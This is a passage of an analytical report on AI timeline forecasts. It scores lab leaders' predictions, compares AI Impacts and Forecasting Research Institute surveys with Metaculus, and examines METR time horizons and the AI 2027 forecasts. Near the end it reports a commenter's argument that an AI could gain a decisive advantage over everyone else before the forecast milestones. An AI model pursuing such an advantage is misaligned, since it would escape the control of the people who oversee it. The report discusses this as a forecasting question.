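| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed |
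| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly met: agents came, their effect on output is unclear |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that work out new insights, likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met in mathematics |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own assessment |

Amodei's misses were much smaller than Musk's. In October 2025 he said that the 90 per cent forecast had come true inside Anthropic, but the company later put the share at just over 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026, and it passed 90 per cent after that. He was therefore more than half a year too early even at his own company, where the share had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025. Simon and Newell were wrong by thirty years on chess. Altman's record looks best partly because he used words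 like "may" and "likely", and partly because his own company judged whether one of his predictions had come true.

Leaders of large laboratories have thus been fairly good at predicting what their next models would do, but poor at predicting when AI would surpass people at everything. Their forecasts about the next models extend a trend that they can measure.

Bigger predictions are still unresolved. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is more a target than a forecast, and OpenAI will be free to decide what counts as meeting it. It would be fairer for outsiders to judge whether most of OpenAI's research had reached AL5,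 the fully autonomous level on Epoch AI's scale.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 people began to argue about whether general AI already existed, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Humans can solve all of the games. The best model in March had scored about 0.5%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, but the higher one is also relevant to what OpenAI's whole product can do. Even the lower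 score is a very large rise in six months.

The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was general AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed that it was, according to an article in the business publication *Expansión* headlined "AGI has arrived". If general AI means matching people at virtually all cognitive work, Marcus has the stronger case, because puzzle games cover a small part of that work and OpenAI's own research agents still needed people's help at the time. It is easier to argue that Astra qualifies under Clune's looser definition, AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Legg's forecast for 2028 could therefore turn out right or wrong on the same facts, depending on which definition the judges use.

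## Expert surveys and scored forecasts

Researchers who make famous predictions are seldom typical of their field. In 1972, two years after the disputed Minsky quotation in *Life*, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll on when machines would reach the intelligence of a human adult. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. The answers fell into three roughly equal groups, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes as 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

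Most of these scientists were far more cautious than Minsky or Simon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three-quarters of their predictions could still come true 43 years later. The 50-year answers failed in 2022, so only the most cautious third or so can still be right. The field as a whole was therefore also too optimistic, though much less so. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the whole poll as a single entry in their collection of predictions, with the same weight as one researcher's remark.

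### Four surveys of AI researchers

Polls on this subject often reach people who already have a special interest in it. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for example, reports a 2012 poll of people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. AI Impacts tries to avoid this by inviting everyone who has recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. For its latest survey it wrote to 19,874 addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

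The main question is when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This requires more than general AI, because it includes physical work. A second question is when machines could take over every occupation.

| Survey | People who answered | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About a century away |
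| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait until AI can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the expected date moved twelve years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those months. A researcher who had expected them would have had little reason to change her answer, so the size of the shift suggests that the 2022 dates were weakly supported.

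A single date also doesn't show how unsure the respondents were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which the combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would surpass people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

Only 10 per cent of the people invited in 2024 replied, compared with about 15 per cent in 2023. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who do not worry about AI might never have opened the invitation. AI Impacts had checked for such bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it can't show whether the people who replied held the same opinions as those in their group who didn't.

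Some features of the survey probably push its dates later. AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because they publish less than they used to. Academics also became wary of bold predictions after the AI winters, as an academic researcher recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). That caution is fading, and the same researcher writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that colleagues would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time.

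The estimates in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) assume that science continues without major disruption, which also makes the dates earlier. A war or a long ban on AI research could delay general AI without proving the respondents wrong.

### Every task or every occupation

In the latest survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 56 years later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the answers differ so much, but thinks the definitions and wording may be partly responsible.

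One possible reason is that "task" suggests something short and well defined, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" suggests the work of a surgeon or a head teacher, who has to deal with surprises for years and answer for the results. The contents of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) show a similar contrast in AI's abilities, with a breakthrough in mathematics listed close to evidence that AI still struggles to run a business.

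The forecast a survey produces depends on how the answers are analysed as well as how the questions are worded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some people for the year in which the chance of a milestone would reach a given level, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. To combine the answers, the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's replies and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two milestones as versions of one question, fits more flexible curves and takes the median.

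| Answers from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The occupation date is 2110 here, not 2116, because the reanalysis recalculated it.) The far ends of such curves shouldn't be taken seriously. Nobody has useful knowledge about AI eight centuries from now, and a date like 2843 depends more on the shape of the curve than on what respondents believed.

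The same answers can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2110, and 2047 has had by far the most publicity. The trend is more informative than any of these dates. Researchers now give earlier dates on both questions than they did in 2022, 17 years earlier when asked about every task and 66 years earlier when asked about every occupation.

### How fast progress would go afterwards

AI Impacts has also asked what would happen once machines could do every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty years. Most researchers therefore expected a dramatic acceleration eventually, but thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

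The survey also asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers, 2016 |
|---|---|
| 81 to 100% | 12% |
| 61 to 80% | 17% |
| 41 to 60% | 21% |
| 21 to 40% | 24% |
| 0 to 20% | 26% |

In 2016, half of the researchers surveyed chose one of the top three answers when asked how likely an intelligence explosion was. In 2023, 53 per cent thought one at least 50 per cent likely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. The survey defined an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The questions were nearly the same in both years, so the two figures are probably comparable. Opinion on an explosion apparently hardly changed, although the date by which researchers expected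 AI to be able to do every task moved 14 years earlier over the same period.

Newer evidence on acceleration is more limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 26 per cent said that AI could already improve itself recursively, and another 21 per cent expected this within two years.

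Cybernews specified that the process should continue with little human involvement. Anthropic's index for August showed no fully autonomous research, so some respondents were probably thinking of something weaker. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

### The panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026 on general AI, for which the institute set a demanding definition:

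- The system is on sale.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance after 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

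People often quote the year 2050 without its condition. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of only 40 per cent by 2050, because they give a 50 per cent chance by then if the condition holds and an 80 per cent chance that it does. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

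A forecast of what panelists will agree on is also slightly different from a forecast of what will exist. People can disagree about whether the same system qualifies, as they did over GPT-6 Astra. An earlier question caused more confusion. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. Their average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. But if every panelist were sure that exactly 23 per cent of the others would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute changed its wording after critics objected (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

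The panel's experts disagree a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. Nearly all of the forecasts were for far slower progress than heads of AI labs have described in their warnings about imminent superintelligence.

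### Dates and definitions side by side

Forecasters who follow AI closely often give earlier dates. As of July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, concentrates on an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions an earlier estimate for general AI by Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

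| Who and when | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Experts on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
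| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a chat test, a reading test and a school mathematics test, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour chat test, exams in many subjects and a programming test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland, an earlier estimate | General AI | About 2031 |

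Much of the spread in dates comes from the differing definitions in the middle column. A system could pass every test on the Metaculus lists and still be unable to do an accountant's job for a year. But the second Metaculus list requires a robot that is skilled with its hands, which the panel's definition does not. Byrnes's range for a brain-like AI, 2030 to 2050, covers most of the dates in the table, although he expects a different kind of system.

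The AI Futures Project's reasoning shows how much a forecast date can depend on two assumptions. It starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In April 2026 the best model could complete 90-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, had assumed that this horizon doubled every 5.5 months and that an Automated Coder would need to handle three-year tasks. According to the project, he changed the doubling time to four months and the required task length to one year.

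A year has 2,000 working hours, so the horizon must double about 12 times to grow from 1.5 hours to three years, which would take about five and a half years at the old rate. Growing to one year takes a little over 10 doublings, or three and a half years at the new rate. The two changes move the date from late 2031 to late 2029. The project's real model is more complicated and uses the horizon mainly to estimate how much effective compute the system would need. Kokotajlo based the faster doubling on measurements, but he shortened the required horizon because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The project's August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

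### Forecasts that have come due

Many short-range forecasts can already be scored, unlike forecasts for 2050. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted METR's 80 per cent horizon for the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' figure implied a doubling about every seven months, much slower than the project's estimate of four months.

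The panel's forecast was also too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. It predicted that models would score 14 per cent on the hardest problems, but they scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. Recent progress has therefore been slower than one of the best-known fast scenarios predicted, but faster than the median expert expected. Benchmark scores can't establish whether general AI will also arrive between the dates the two forecasts give.

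Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but a person can hold either belief without the other. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, mainly because they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmarks. Even if both correctly predicted the same score, neither would have to change his date for general AI.

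### What nobody asked about small teams

The AI Impacts surveys cover what AI will be able to do and when, but not how many people will build it, what it will cost or how soon rivals will follow. A researcher who expects Google to build general AI in 2042 would therefore give the same answer as one who expects a lone programmer to build it that year. Even the answers about takeoff concern progress in the whole world, and don't give the odds that one lab or person will suddenly pull ahead.

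A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 survey results argued that an AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before machines could do every task or every occupation. If so, even someone who knew exactly when machines would reach those milestones could be caught off guard by an earlier breakout.

The samples are also poorly suited to judging an evolutionary algorithm. AI Impacts drew its latest sample from researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Evolutionary computation has its own conferences, such as GECCO, and specialists who publish only there would not have been invited. They might be too optimistic about their method, as people working on general AI may be about theirs, but they would know more about what evolutionary algorithms can do.

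The most relevant answer comes from the Cybernews poll, in which 52 per cent of respondents said that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 66 per cent said that it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must have said both, so some researchers apparently expect the breakthrough soon. A small team with a new idea could then build general AI, but so could a large lab that had the idea first or copied it.

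A survey could ask about the story of the three researchers directly. It could ask for the chance that the first developer of general AI will have fewer than 50 staff, that the decisive training run will cost less than $1 million, that an automatic search will find the main design, and that no rival will catch up within a year. Each question after the first should be asked on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, so that a respondent's answers can be multiplied to give the chance of the whole story.
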